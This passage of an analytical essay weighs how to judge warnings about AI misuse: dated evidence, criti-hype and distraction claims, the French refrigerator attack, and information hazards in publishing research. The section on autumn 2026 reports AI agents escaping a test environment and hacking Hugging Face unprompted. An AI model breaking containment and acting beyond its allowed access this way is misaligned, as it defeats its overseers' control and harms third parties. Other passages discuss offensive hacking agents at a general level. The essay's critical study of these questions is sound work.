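Defenders reply that the method doesn't require anyone to wait. Goldstein and Sastry tell policymakers not to "focus exclusively on any one stage", and plausibility tests can be run before release. I think many of them would say a better reply is that people can take drastic action while making only a modest claim.

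OpenAI has taken precautions against risks without claiming to have confirmed them. When it launched its ChatGPT agent, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the stronger safeguards anyway. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security rules.

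This is a good answer, although "cannot rule out" is vague. It could mean a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and people can say it about almost anything they haven't tested. It becomes informative when the author says which tests would have ruled out the danger and how the model did on them. In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned strong results in preliminary evaluations but gave no scores.

Evidence can also become outdated. Anterola and colleagues report results from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Two models released in February 2026 each failed to finish it in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, announced that April, finished it in six of ten. A careful author could have written in February that the leading models tested couldn't complete the attack, and that claim would have been out of date within two months.

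Something similar may have happened to the low rating Kapoor and colleagues gave to automated flaw-finding. They assumed better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The 2026 results make that assumption look much less safe, though they come from closed models and so don't overturn a finding about open ones.

Defenders would point out that readers can see this only because Kapoor and colleagues wrote the assumption down. Their remedy is to date the claim, name the models and give the conditions. The conditions matter because models get further through the simulated attack when they have more computing power, so a model that fails with a little may succeed with more. But dating a claim doesn't get anyone to update it, and people go on quoting the abstract for years.

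### When nobody has looked

A lack of evidence of misuse means little if nobody has looked for it, or if the search was unlikely to find it. Suppose thieves use the voice cloner in 20 thefts in its first year, and investigators identify the software in 2% of such cases. The chance that they identify it in none of the 20 is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so they would probably find no misuse even though 20 thefts had occurred. With 200 thefts, that chance would be under 2%, so finding no misuse would be good evidence that there had been fewer than 200.

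A writer making a measured claim about misuse has to describe who looked for it, where, and how likely they were to notice it. For a closed model, this can be hard for outsiders to check because the company holds the logs, and Goldstein and Sastry note that no third party verifies whether companies would catch particular misuses. For an open model, there may be no logs.

Researchers can compare their estimates of cyberattacks with thousands of real ones, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put the modern base rate at effectively zero. This leaves almost nothing to check a forecast against, and Google DeepMind calls its own estimates of harm from biological weapons "highly uncertain" for this reason. Even careful authors therefore rely on expert judgement here, much as Bengio does, and can only be open about it. Anterola and colleagues proposed a common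 threshold for cyberattacks based on the simulated network. For biology, they declined to set one that anybody could apply today, and listed the measurements needed first.

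## The case that alarm serves as publicity and distracts from present harm

When nobody has measured a danger, readers have to rely on the judgement of the person warning about it, and they may reasonably ask what that person stands to gain. Many of the people who know most about AI misuse work for companies that sell AI. A company that says its model is too dangerous to release is also saying that the model is very capable.

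People who distrust alarm tend to claim both that warnings advertise a product's power and that worry about future harms takes attention away from people the technology is already hurting. Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose a company sold the invented voice cloner and warned that its copies could fool your mother. The warning would be excellent advertising, but it might also get families to agree on a password, which would protect them from scams that already happen. Or suppose a university group with nothing to sell warned that cloned voices would one day corrupt trials. A police fraud unit might then spend a year preparing for forged court recordings while pensioners kept losing their savings to phone scams.

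### Where the word "criti-hype" comes from

Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts what promoters say about a technology's power and so amplifies it. Vinsel had mainly academics and journalists in mind. For example, a start-up might boast that its software controls what people buy, and a professor might then write a book about the end of free will without checking whether the software increases sales. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, use David Brock's related phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have.

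The word's meaning has since widened. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) uses it for "hyperbolic self-criticism" by the companies. This charge is more serious, because a company may profit from exaggerating its own product's dangers, whereas Vinsel's professor helps the start-up by accident.

Emily Bender, a linguist and one of the best-known critics of AI hype, thinks the problem starts with the name. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) says it has been a marketing term since it was coined to cover several unrelated research problems in a grant proposal. People now apply it to chess programs, chatbots and systems that predict protein shapes, as if they were all one technology. Opponents of the industry can make the same mistake. In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that people who protest against "AI" as a single agent reinforce corporate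 hype.

An author can act on this criticism without accepting the rest of the case. For example, a voice-cloning group could write "Our model can copy a voice from 5 seconds of speech" rather than "AI can now steal your voice," which gives free advertising to many products the group never tested.

### The argument of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their models had also reached outside networks during tests. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above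 10%.

Critics replied quickly. That October, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had spent years setting the terms of the debate. By Ball's account, technology companies promote a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand, and the danger of those inventions becomes further proof of their genius. Ball doesn't think they are necessarily lying, because they now seem to believe the myth. This makes Ball's argument harder to answer, since a sincere warning could still work as publicity.

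Jones makes the commercial accusation more directly, arguing that companies would pay dearly for a tenth of the coverage these predictions get, and that journalists repeat round numbers like 10% without asking where they came from. When a new "catastrophe" arrives, Jones can no longer tell whether it is real or "an IPO lurks around the corner". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, is more concerned with distraction. Sinha complains that safety fears "completely hijacked" public discussion that month, as they seem to about once a year, and that the language people use for AI misdirects their concern. The British writer Richard Seymour called AI risk "100 percent bullshit" and a public-relations game.

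Nearly all of this criticism answers claims about extinction, usually by a machine that has escaped human control. The American publisher Nathan Robinson asked what the mechanism would be. That is a good question to put to Coxon, but the mechanism of voice-clone fraud is well known, because criminals already phone people and ask for money. A reader whom Ball persuades about extinction has therefore learned very little about misuse. Even Jones, who grants that AI could pose serious risks by building bioweapons or attacking infrastructure, means "rogue AI", not people who use AI as a weapon.

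Some critics do answer misuse warnings. *The AI Security Shakedown*, a blog post, criticizes an Anthropic report about attackers who had used its model Claude. Anthropic wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out large attacks of the same kind. It justified continuing to release such models by saying that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. The post summarizes this as a sales pitch in which a company reveals that criminals abused its product, predicts that they will do so again, and recommends the product as protection.

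This criticism fairly describes the argument in Anthropic's report, and readers should notice that the company selling the defence also holds the logs that show the attack. But the criticism doesn't bear on whether the attack happened or whether Claude helps defenders. A company that had found a real attack and believed it had a real defence would probably write much the same report.

The row over the Hugging Face hack also shows how easily people shift from one kind of risk to the other. *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired* offers the reassurance that this was still "just human beings using and abusing software", though at new scale and speed. That isn't much comfort to people worried about misuse, who fear exactly this. The description also doesn't fit the incident well, since nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* takes the opposite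 view, that few people were ready to face the implications of the first publicly known attack of this kind. Its columnist disclosed being engaged to an Anthropic employee.

Several specialists found the hacks worrying and the publicity suspicious. In UW News' *Q&A* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo wondered whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, though he still called the behaviour concerning. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, blamed complex systems that companies run without standard safeguards. She said the results don't surprise security experts, but others sensationalise them as AI risk. Noah Smith, a computer scientist, wanted to know more about "the cage the beast was in", meaning the agents' access, tools and safeguards. Without those details, nobody can say how far the result applies elsewhere.

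### Lawson's five tactics and the French refrigerators

The most detailed criticism of a misuse warning that autumn concerned supermarket fridges. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers broke into refrigeration controllers across France and raised the temperatures. According to CERT-FR's government report *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026), the attack affected about 700 sites and caused large losses of food and at least 15 fires.

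On 22 October Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies, published a post about AI agents attacking American banks. He added that the French attacks "may have been facilitated by agents". The next day Sean Lawson, a scholar of how people talk about cyber threats, criticised the post in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic* (2026). He finds five tactics in it and in related news coverage.

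*Conflation* means treating different threats as one. In his post, Marcus grouped the fridges with bank accounts, deepfakes, disinformation, a Latin American "Cybercartel" and AI's effects on education. The combined threat looks larger than any of its parts, and it is harder to address because each part needs a different remedy. Updating a supermarket's fridge controllers, for example, won't help a teacher whose students have stopped writing their own essays.

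*Strategic ambiguity* is vagueness that lets readers supply the alarming part themselves. A writer can hint at severity with words like "ominously" and "mayhem" without naming any effect, or can describe a definite event and leave its cause open, as Marcus did with the fridges. A claim that agents "may have been" responsible is almost impossible to disprove, and many readers will remember it without the "may".

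*Appropriation* means taking the fear that one kind of event has caused and attaching it to another kind. Lawson's textbook example is an Associated Press story that said it was unclear whether the attack involved AI, then immediately discussed AI's role in the rise of cyber incidents. An academic the agency interviewed raised the possibility that an AI lab's experiment had caused the attack.

*Turning fact into fiction* goes one step further, because the writer attributes a real event to the feared cause without evidence. The fridge attack was a real cyberattack, and the AI agents would be the fictional part. Marcus supported his sentence with a link to the Wikipedia article on the attack, but Lawson found that the article didn't mention AI agents.

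*Determinism* means presenting a possible future as certain. The academic in the AP story said people "should absolutely expect" more such attacks because of AI. Lawson adds that critics of AI often use this tactic while complaining about it in others.

Marcus's example is closer to what Vinsel first described, in which a critic of the industry credits its products with doing more than anyone has shown they did. Marcus has no AI model to sell, so he isn't advertising a product as a company would.

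### What is known about AI's part in the attack

Lawson wrote before anyone had publicly identified the attackers, but could already draw on a *Politico* report that experts thought the attackers had "most likely used traditional methods" on devices needlessly exposed to the internet. Later evidence has mostly supported the experts' view.

The first news reports pointed to old software. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, cited a French broadcaster's report that the attackers had targeted older software on controllers made by Danfoss, a Danish company. Poireault (2026), in *I spoke to the team who saw the French supermarket hack coming*, reported that bugs that could allow such an attack had been known for over a year. Security experts told Reuters that the attack looked easy. Satter and Stargardter (2026), in *French officials accuse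 Iran of being behind refrigerator hacks*, reported that the company behind many of the units said several were obsolete or running outdated firmware, the software built into a device.

On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Martin (2026), in *France blames Iran for fridge cyberattacks, says some caused fires*, lists the investigators' evidence, which included traces of Farsi text, and tools and infrastructure that the unit had used to scout other industrial equipment. Martin doesn't mention AI. The unit also had practice, since CERT-FR notes that it had claimed a campaign against an Israeli maker of industrial controllers in 2023 and, in spring 2026, attacks on equipment that included Israeli refrigeration systems.

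The attackers could still have used AI, perhaps by asking a chatbot to write a script or help find exposed devices, and the fridges would hold no trace of it. *Politico* noted that most people on both sides of cybersecurity now use AI models to work faster. But the attack can be explained without AI. A state-backed unit with years of experience broke into badly maintained equipment through known weaknesses. Any marginal risk from AI would be whatever it added to that, and nobody has published evidence that it added anything.

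Marcus could have written that attackers had sabotaged refrigerators at hundreds of French supermarkets, that no one had shown they used AI agents, and that experts suspected ordinary methods. That would have been accurate at the time and made it obvious that the sabotage didn't belong in a list of AI attacks.

Lawson's tactics are less useful for judging whether a warning is true. Anyone who warns early has to write "may" and talk about the future, so a hostile reader could find ambiguity and determinism in almost any honest warning. It matters more whether the writer also says how much evidence there is and which other explanation is more likely. The AP reporters said that AI's role was unclear, while Marcus wrote "may" but gave readers no sign that anyone doubted it.

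The case gives the distraction claim some support, though less than it might seem to. Updating the controllers and taking them off the open internet was dull work that had nothing to do with AI, and a shop owner who worried about AI agents might have overlooked it. But people had neglected this work long before Marcus wrote anything, and they kept neglecting it even after the first attack was widely reported. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an investigation by the security company Sekoia, describes a second wave on the night of 1 November that hit refrigeration in around a dozen European countries. At three sites of the French blood service, attackers reprogrammed cold rooms to reach 110°C before staff stepped in.

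### Does fear of the future crowd out the present?

Scholars who make the distraction argument say that discussing uncontrollable AI takes thought, money and regulators' time away from harms like biased policing. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, by which they mean AI beyond human control, not criminal misuse of AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that such speculation hinders regulation of AI's actual harms.

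Their review is good evidence about the quality of that literature, but it can't show that work on existential risk displaced work on present harm. They chose papers that focus on existential risk, which naturally cover catastrophe more than policing. To show displacement, they would need to know what the same scholars or regulators would have worked on otherwise. The political examples have the same weakness. In 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament. The speech shows that the warning reached her, but it doesn't show that she dropped another issue because of it.

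In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more.

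This is the best evidence on the question, and it counts against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people have a fixed supply of worry. But survey respondents can say they are very worried about everything, while a parliamentary committee has limited time. If it can hold ten hearings a year and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, even if every member cares as much about fraud as before. The experiments also measured opinions just after people had read some headlines, whereas critics like Sinha complain about years of coverage. A more direct test would count hearings, inspectors' hours or news stories on present harms before and after a surge of alarm like that of September 2026.

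Misuse warnings should be less likely than extinction warnings to distract from present harm, because the future harm is often a larger version of a present one. A bank that prepares for better voice clones will probably also stop some of today's fraud. Distraction is more likely when the warning concerns something very different from current crime, such as a novel pathogen, and the same few officials have to deal with both.

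Some people on the left think critics pay too much attention to hype. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* asks whether toning down companies' advertising would make things any better. On this view, much of the damage comes from what language models do and from the people who use them to gain power, and more modest marketing would change neither.

Chirag Shah, who studies information and AI at the University of Washington, partly agrees with critics who say the large labs are creating a scare to distract people. He also agrees with those who warn about security threats from the most advanced models, and told UW News that the two views are not "mutually exclusive".

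### What a motive can show

A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. A burglar-alarm salesman who tells you about three break-ins on your street wants to sell you an alarm, but the break-ins may well have happened, so it makes sense to check with the neighbours.

A warning should count for less when whoever gives it wants publicity. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real before anyone warns about it. An independent researcher would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the researcher's warning raises the chance to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. A company that wants publicity would also warn 90% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it weren't, so its warning raises the chance only to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%.

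If a danger has a 10% chance of being real, and a company would warn about it just as often whether or not it was real, the chance stays at 10% after the warning. A motive can make a warning useless as evidence, but it would count against the danger only if the company were more likely to warn when there was nothing to fear. Critics therefore can't conclude from the motive alone that the warning is false. The companies accused of seeking publicity over GPT-2 and Claude Mythos could have been doing so and still been right about the risk.

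The left-wing writer Leigh Phillips argued to fellow socialists in *Jacobin* in September 2026 that the possibility of criti-hype, deliberate or not, "should not substitute for examining evidence". The article, *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), appeared after Senator Bernie Sanders had announced plans for a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Phillips admits that the suspicion of hype looks reasonable after cryptocurrency, the Metaverse and a long run of predicted disasters that never came, but points out that there is a wolf in the story of the boy who cried wolf. For Phillips, the lesson of the story is that people should be rigorous about evidence and change their minds when the evidence changes.

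Phillips then identifies quite a few people who raise the alarm without profiting from it, including independent academics, whistleblowers and regulators. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about risks to the banking system. Phillips adds that people don't have to find extinction especially plausible to think that advanced AI could do far more damage than the sceptics allow.

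This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the whole worry is a sales campaign. It is weaker against Ball, who could say that outsiders have absorbed the industry's story too. Ten honest regulators who all rely on the same company announcement add little evidence to it. An independent warning is most useful when it draws on evidence the company doesn't control, such as a bank's fraud records or a test that outsiders designed and ran.

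## The case for withholding details, and the case for publishing them

Outsiders can test a warning only if they know roughly how the harm would happen, but the same information could also help a criminal. Suppose the voice-cloning group gets a clone past a bank's voice check. If it writes only that "some voice checks may be vulnerable to synthetic speech", the warning is too vague for banks to act on or sceptics to test. If it names the bank, describes the recordings that worked and posts the software, anyone could test the result, but criminals could use the same details to rob the bank's customers.

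People who want to control the details mostly agree that the group should warn somebody, but they disagree about whom to tell and how much. Their critics ask who will check the details that stay secret.

### When true information does harm

Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from a philosophy paper, *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011). Bostrom uses the term for risks that arise when people spread true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He leaves aside the harm done by lies and false alarms.

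A *data hazard* comes from specific details, such as a weapon's blueprint. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea whose details a skilled person could work out alone, and sometimes just showing that something is possible can create one. An *attention hazard* arises when someone draws attention to a potent possibility, even one that is already public. This matters because there are many ways to do harm, and an adversary has to search for a good one. When experts publicly agree on their own side's worst weakness, they shorten that search.

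This is a problem for anyone giving a warning, since warnings are meant to draw attention. The voice-cloning group could remove every technical detail from its paper and still tell fraudsters that voice checks are worth trying to fool. Conspicuous silence can also backfire. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A lab that announces it has a result too dangerous to publish may attract more imitators than one that publishes a dull paper.

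Bostrom catalogues these hazards and shows that a warning can teach the wrong people, but he does not estimate how common or serious the hazards are.

*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) makes the idea of an attention hazard easier to apply by asking what criminals are already doing. Those who use a similar method are likely to notice a new one without help. In 2019 the paper could still give voice-clone phishing as an example of an attention hazard. Criminals clearly know about it now, so saying that scammers might clone voices gives little away, but naming a bank whose check fails to detect cloned voices would still give them useful information.

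They also point out that a scammer may have to convince a superior that a new technique is worth the money, and that an authoritative third party can make the argument for him. This is a reason to avoid alarmist framing, apart from any concern about frightening the public. An expert who calls voice cloning devastatingly effective without having measured it gives the scammer an endorsement to show his superior.

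Researchers can limit an attention hazard by being careful with journalists, but this caution may also delay defenses. Phone companies, for example, may not make caller numbers harder to fake until the public is worried.

### Forbidden knowledge

In *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, Hagendorff (2019) makes a stronger case for restriction. Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. Hagendorff discusses only knowledge that is dangerous because of what others could do with it, and thinks whether it should be published depends on the society that would receive it. The same result might therefore be safe to publish in one decade and not in another.

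Hagendorff ranks what researchers can release by how much it helps a stranger, from least to most: the bare idea, a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, training data, trained models, source code and a ready-made product. In 2019, the makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, released pseudocode but withheld the full code because they thought it would do the poker world more harm than good.

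Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang built a program to guess people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. They argued that hiding the result would deprive people of the chance to protect themselves and lawmakers of the chance to act. Hagendorff thinks their hope for a tolerant, well-educated public sounds naive. John Leuner, who later replicated the study, published his findings but kept the source of his photographs secret, which made misuse slightly harder but also made the replication harder to check. The case for publishing depends heavily on what people can do once warned. They can't easily change their faces, so nearly all of the benefit would have to come from legislation.

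Researchers often say that if they don't publish something, someone else will. Hagendorff's first reply is that good behaviour spreads, so restraint by one group encourages it in others. The studies he cites include work on solar panels and sustainable diets, but laboratories competing for customers may not influence each other the way neighbours do. His second reply is better: someone else only *might* publish, and a delay could be useful in the meantime.

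Hagendorff is less careful about past harm. He suggests that election manipulation of the kind associated with Cambridge Analytica might have been avoided if psychologists had not published their work on predicting personality from online behaviour. His evidence is that such targeting gets more people to click on adverts, which does not show that it can change an election. Anyone who asks scientists to keep results secret should have evidence at least as strong as the scientists would have needed to publish them.

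### What a group can hold back

Ovadya and Whittlestone divide release decisions into what to release, when, and to whom. Their list of things a group might publish includes "harmful use case ideas", at varying levels of detail. The paragraph about misuse is therefore part of what the group releases, and the group can decide how much detail to include, as it does with the code.

The group could reassess the risk every two months, or wait for some event such as another team publishing the same method, instead of fixing a delay in advance. It could also limit access to people who have passed an audit, but someone has to vet them, and Ovadya and Whittlestone report that researchers were often doing this themselves with hurried Google searches.

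They name four obstacles to the agreement. Two harmless papers can combine into something dangerous. Progress may come in such small steps that no single paper seems worth stopping. The purpose of a whole field may be the problem, since a program that talks convincingly can comfort people or manipulate them. And a group that ignores the agreement gains an advantage over groups that keep it.

Even so, delay can slow what they call the *access ratchet*, the path-dependent spread of a tool as it becomes easier to use. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions in live video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into a convenient product, and its makers hadn't shared their code. If a tool hasn't been misused, that may only be because nobody has made it easy to use yet.

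### What tips the balance

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research prevents more misuse than it causes. They leave out accidents and the other benefits of open science, so a paper could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

Publication helps attackers only if they wouldn't otherwise have discovered the same thing themselves or heard it from other criminals. They also have to notice the research, understand it, and have whatever else the crime requires. The work left to do after reading a paper can range from almost none to years. Research on defence can help attackers too, because someone who knows how a detector works can practise evading it.

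Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the research but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Who is in the zone depends on what researchers release. A new insight may help a strong laboratory that narrowly missed it. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and trained weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model.

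For defenders, the model comes down to these questions:

- **Did they know already?** If a technology has one obvious misuse, sounding the alarm is redundant. If there are many hidden weaknesses, news of a particular one is valuable.
- **Can they use the information?** They need the skill to apply it, and publication is more useful if it brings in extra people to work on a solution.
- **Is there a good solution?** The weakness may be fundamental to the system, or the attack may be too hard to detect or too powerful to stop.
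- **Can the solution reach everyone?** The owner of a website can change its code once, but nobody can replace every lock in a city overnight.

The greater the possible harm, the more the answer matters in either direction.

### A flaw to publish and a method to keep

In the first of two invented findings, the voice-cloning group discovers a bug in software that many banks use for voice checks. Thieves have a 60% chance of finding the bug without help, and if they exploit it while every bank is exposed, customers lose 100 units.

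If the group says nothing, the expected loss is 60 units. If it tells only the software's maker, which issues a routine update, perhaps 60% of banks install it and the other 40% stay exposed, so the expected loss is 0.6 × 40, or 24 units. If the group publishes the flaw once the update is ready, every thief learns of it, but 95% of banks hurry to install the update and the expected loss falls to 5 units.

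In the second case, the group invents a way of making voice clones that fool close relatives on the phone. Thieves have a 20% chance of working out the method on their own, and if they did, they would take 100 units. No update can fix this, and a warning would at most get one family in ten to agree on a password.

| Finding | Say nothing | Tell without the details | Publish in full |
|---|---|---|---|
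| Mistake in bank software | 60 | 24 (maker only) | 5 (after the update) |
| Clones that fool relatives | 20 | 18 (public warning) | 81 |

The 81 is 0.9 × 90, assuming that publication gives thieves a 90% chance of getting the method and that a tenth of families protect themselves. A warning without the method does slightly better than silence, at 0.2 × 90, or 18 units. But silence would have been better if the warning gave thieves the idea and raised their chance of getting the method from 20% to more than about 22%. If thieves already had a 90% chance of getting the method, publishing it would do no more damage than the warning.

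That last case exposes a disagreement about what to count. Kapoor and colleagues measure marginal risk against whatever people can already do. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore the arguments that another group will publish soon or that a paper adds only a little to the literature, and to ask instead what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". Otherwise a hundred groups could each correctly say that their own paper made hardly any difference, even if the papers together made a large one. Their test works well for research that others could still hold back, but it is harder to defend for tools that people have already downloaded.

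### Why the rules for software may not carry over

In computer security, "responsible disclosure" means keeping a software flaw quiet until its maker has had time to fix it. OpenAI borrowed the term for its staged release of GPT-2, and people who wanted faster publication borrowed arguments from the same field. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too heavily on the comparison with computer security.

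Software flaws are unusually good candidates for publication because attackers can often find them independently, programmers can often fix them within weeks, and the fix may install automatically. Flaws in other systems can be much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher with a computer security background published a weakness in the master-key systems used in large buildings, and wrote that no simple and fully effective remedy existed short of replacing them. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. With nuclear weapons, publication favors attackers even more, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against a nuclear attack.

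AI often imitates people, so those who misuse it may exploit an ordinary social habit. By 2019 criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice to get money over the phone. They relied on people recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that can't be fixed with an update as software can. Telling everyone to distrust what they hear may also lead them to distrust true things.

Automatic detection is only a partial answer. The team behind Grover, a program that wrote fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it, found that once their detector had filtered out the obvious fakes, the rest were harder to catch. A phone-fraud detector might have to listen to private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Large technology companies often have to provide the defence, but they employ many AI researchers and may well discover the important facts without publication.

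Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in "a significant fraction of cases", more often than in computer security. They call their analysis preliminary and have no data to estimate that fraction. The model is more useful for identifying where two people disagree than for settling a case, since other guesses would make the table above look quite different.

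AI may be weakening the case for disclosure in computer security as well. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, study AI agents that break into computer systems. Honest testers use these agents to find weaknesses, and operating them takes much less skill than operating older tools. The authors argue that a developer should withhold a tool if it helps attackers significantly more than defenders, and they acknowledge that this contradicts the hacker community's tradition of full disclosure. They also note that a withheld program may not stay secret, because language models can help people reconstruct its source code.

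### The case for openness

The most basic argument for publishing is that it lets other people check whether the result is true. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) classifies 94% of the papers at five leading AI conferences in 2024 as empirical. A reader can check a mathematical proof on the page, but needs code, data and a full description of the method to check an experiment. Dangerous results need checking too. If the voice-cloning group made a mistake and its clones can't pass the bank's check, secrecy would keep others from finding the mistake, and the bank might spend millions replacing a check that worked.

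Defenders also need material to work with. Grover's developers argued that malicious groups could build their own generator anyway, so honest researchers should have one to study. In computer security, supporters of full disclosure argue that publicity forces companies to fix flaws they would rather ignore.

Restrictions can accidentally hinder defenders. In 2013 governments extended the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on arms exports, to cover intrusion software. Happe and colleagues describe how this threatened routine work such as sharing information about software flaws across borders, until protests from researchers and software companies led governments to narrow the rules. Attackers don't apply for export licences, so such a rule can easily slow down defenders rather than attackers.

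The last argument concerns power, because a group that keeps a result secret can go on using it and decide who else may. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes access to the leading models and the computers that run them as already concentrated in a few companies and elite institutions, mainly in rich countries. Even Bostrom, who catalogued the dangers of knowledge, warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that access to secrets brings status, and that for many insiders it is "the chief source of their power". Bostrom also warns that if scientists get used to hiding inconvenient truths for good reasons, the habit of telling the truth may weaken generally.

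### Secret evidence and who may see it

When researchers publish a warning without its evidence, readers cannot tell whether that evidence is strong, weak or nonexistent. Even if the secrecy is justified, sceptics are right to give the warning less weight than one they could check.

Researchers can withhold the riskiest details and still publish some evidence. The simplest way is to publish aggregate results. The voice-cloning group could report that clones passed in 12 of 40 attempts and leave out the bank's name and the recordings. Readers would learn how large the problem is, but they couldn't tell whether the group had picked a bank that was easy to fool. Researchers can also test a harmless substitute and publish that test in full, although this leaves open how closely the substitute resembles the real thing. Bengio and colleagues describe this practice in work on biological and chemical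 weapons, where information hazards, treaties and classified data leave gaps in the evidence.

Controlled access, which Hagendorff favours, goes further by letting approved people use a model over the internet while the owner keeps the code. The owner can then limit how often they use it and ban certain purposes. An independent fraud researcher could repeat the voice-clone test this way without getting a copy of the cloning model. But the owner also gains some influence over who can criticise the model, and Hagendorff lists concentration of power as the likely side effect.

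With outside review, a few people see the evidence and everyone else learns only their conclusion. The earlier example of a publicity-seeking company shows why this can be valuable. The company's warning alone raised the chance of a real danger from 10% to about 14%. Suppose a reviewer who examines the secret evidence would confirm a real danger 90% of the time and a false one 10% of the time. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the company's, a confirmation raises the chance from 14% to about 60% without telling the public anything it could misuse. Most of that gain disappears if the company can rewrite the review.

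In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised something similar days later. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), both companies still sought significant control over what evaluators could publish in negotiations that autumn, because they feared exposing trade secrets. One person who knew of past dealings said that what a lab considers a crucial secret can overlap with what a reader needs to judge a model's risk.

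The companies' positions differed. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and findings, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. That last permission is easy to grant and helps a lot, because a reader who knows about a cut can ask for the reason. It would help more if the evaluator could also say whether the missing passage contained a trade secret or instructions for causing harm.

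### Are laboratories publishing less?

Companies seem to have become more secretive, though the evidence is patchy and mostly concerns commercial secrets. In February 2024, Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reported that leading firms were asking employees to keep their results quiet and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. For a decade, these firms had attracted academics partly by promising they could publish. The article attributed the change to the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a later study that found the industry was withholding key information.

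In a July 2026 study, the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues looked for papers from 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, that had existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted only papers with an employee as first or corresponding author. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026), an article in *China Science Daily*, reports that they found 2,077 and that more than half of the companies had none. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more such papers. Together, the unicorns produced about one in every thousand AI papers of 2025. Ioannidis called this "a very weird paradox" for a field that is supposedly reshaping science, in remarks reproduced by the blog Roughly Daily.

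These totals can't show a decline, because they don't compare one year with another. They also leave out the blog posts and technical reports where many companies now announce their work, and by definition they exclude companies listed on the stock market, such as Google's parent. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its claims.

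Researchers gave commercial reasons for the silence. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, said a drug company can patent what it publishes, whereas an AI company often gains little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist, cited Google's 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of the design, but nobody pays it for using them.

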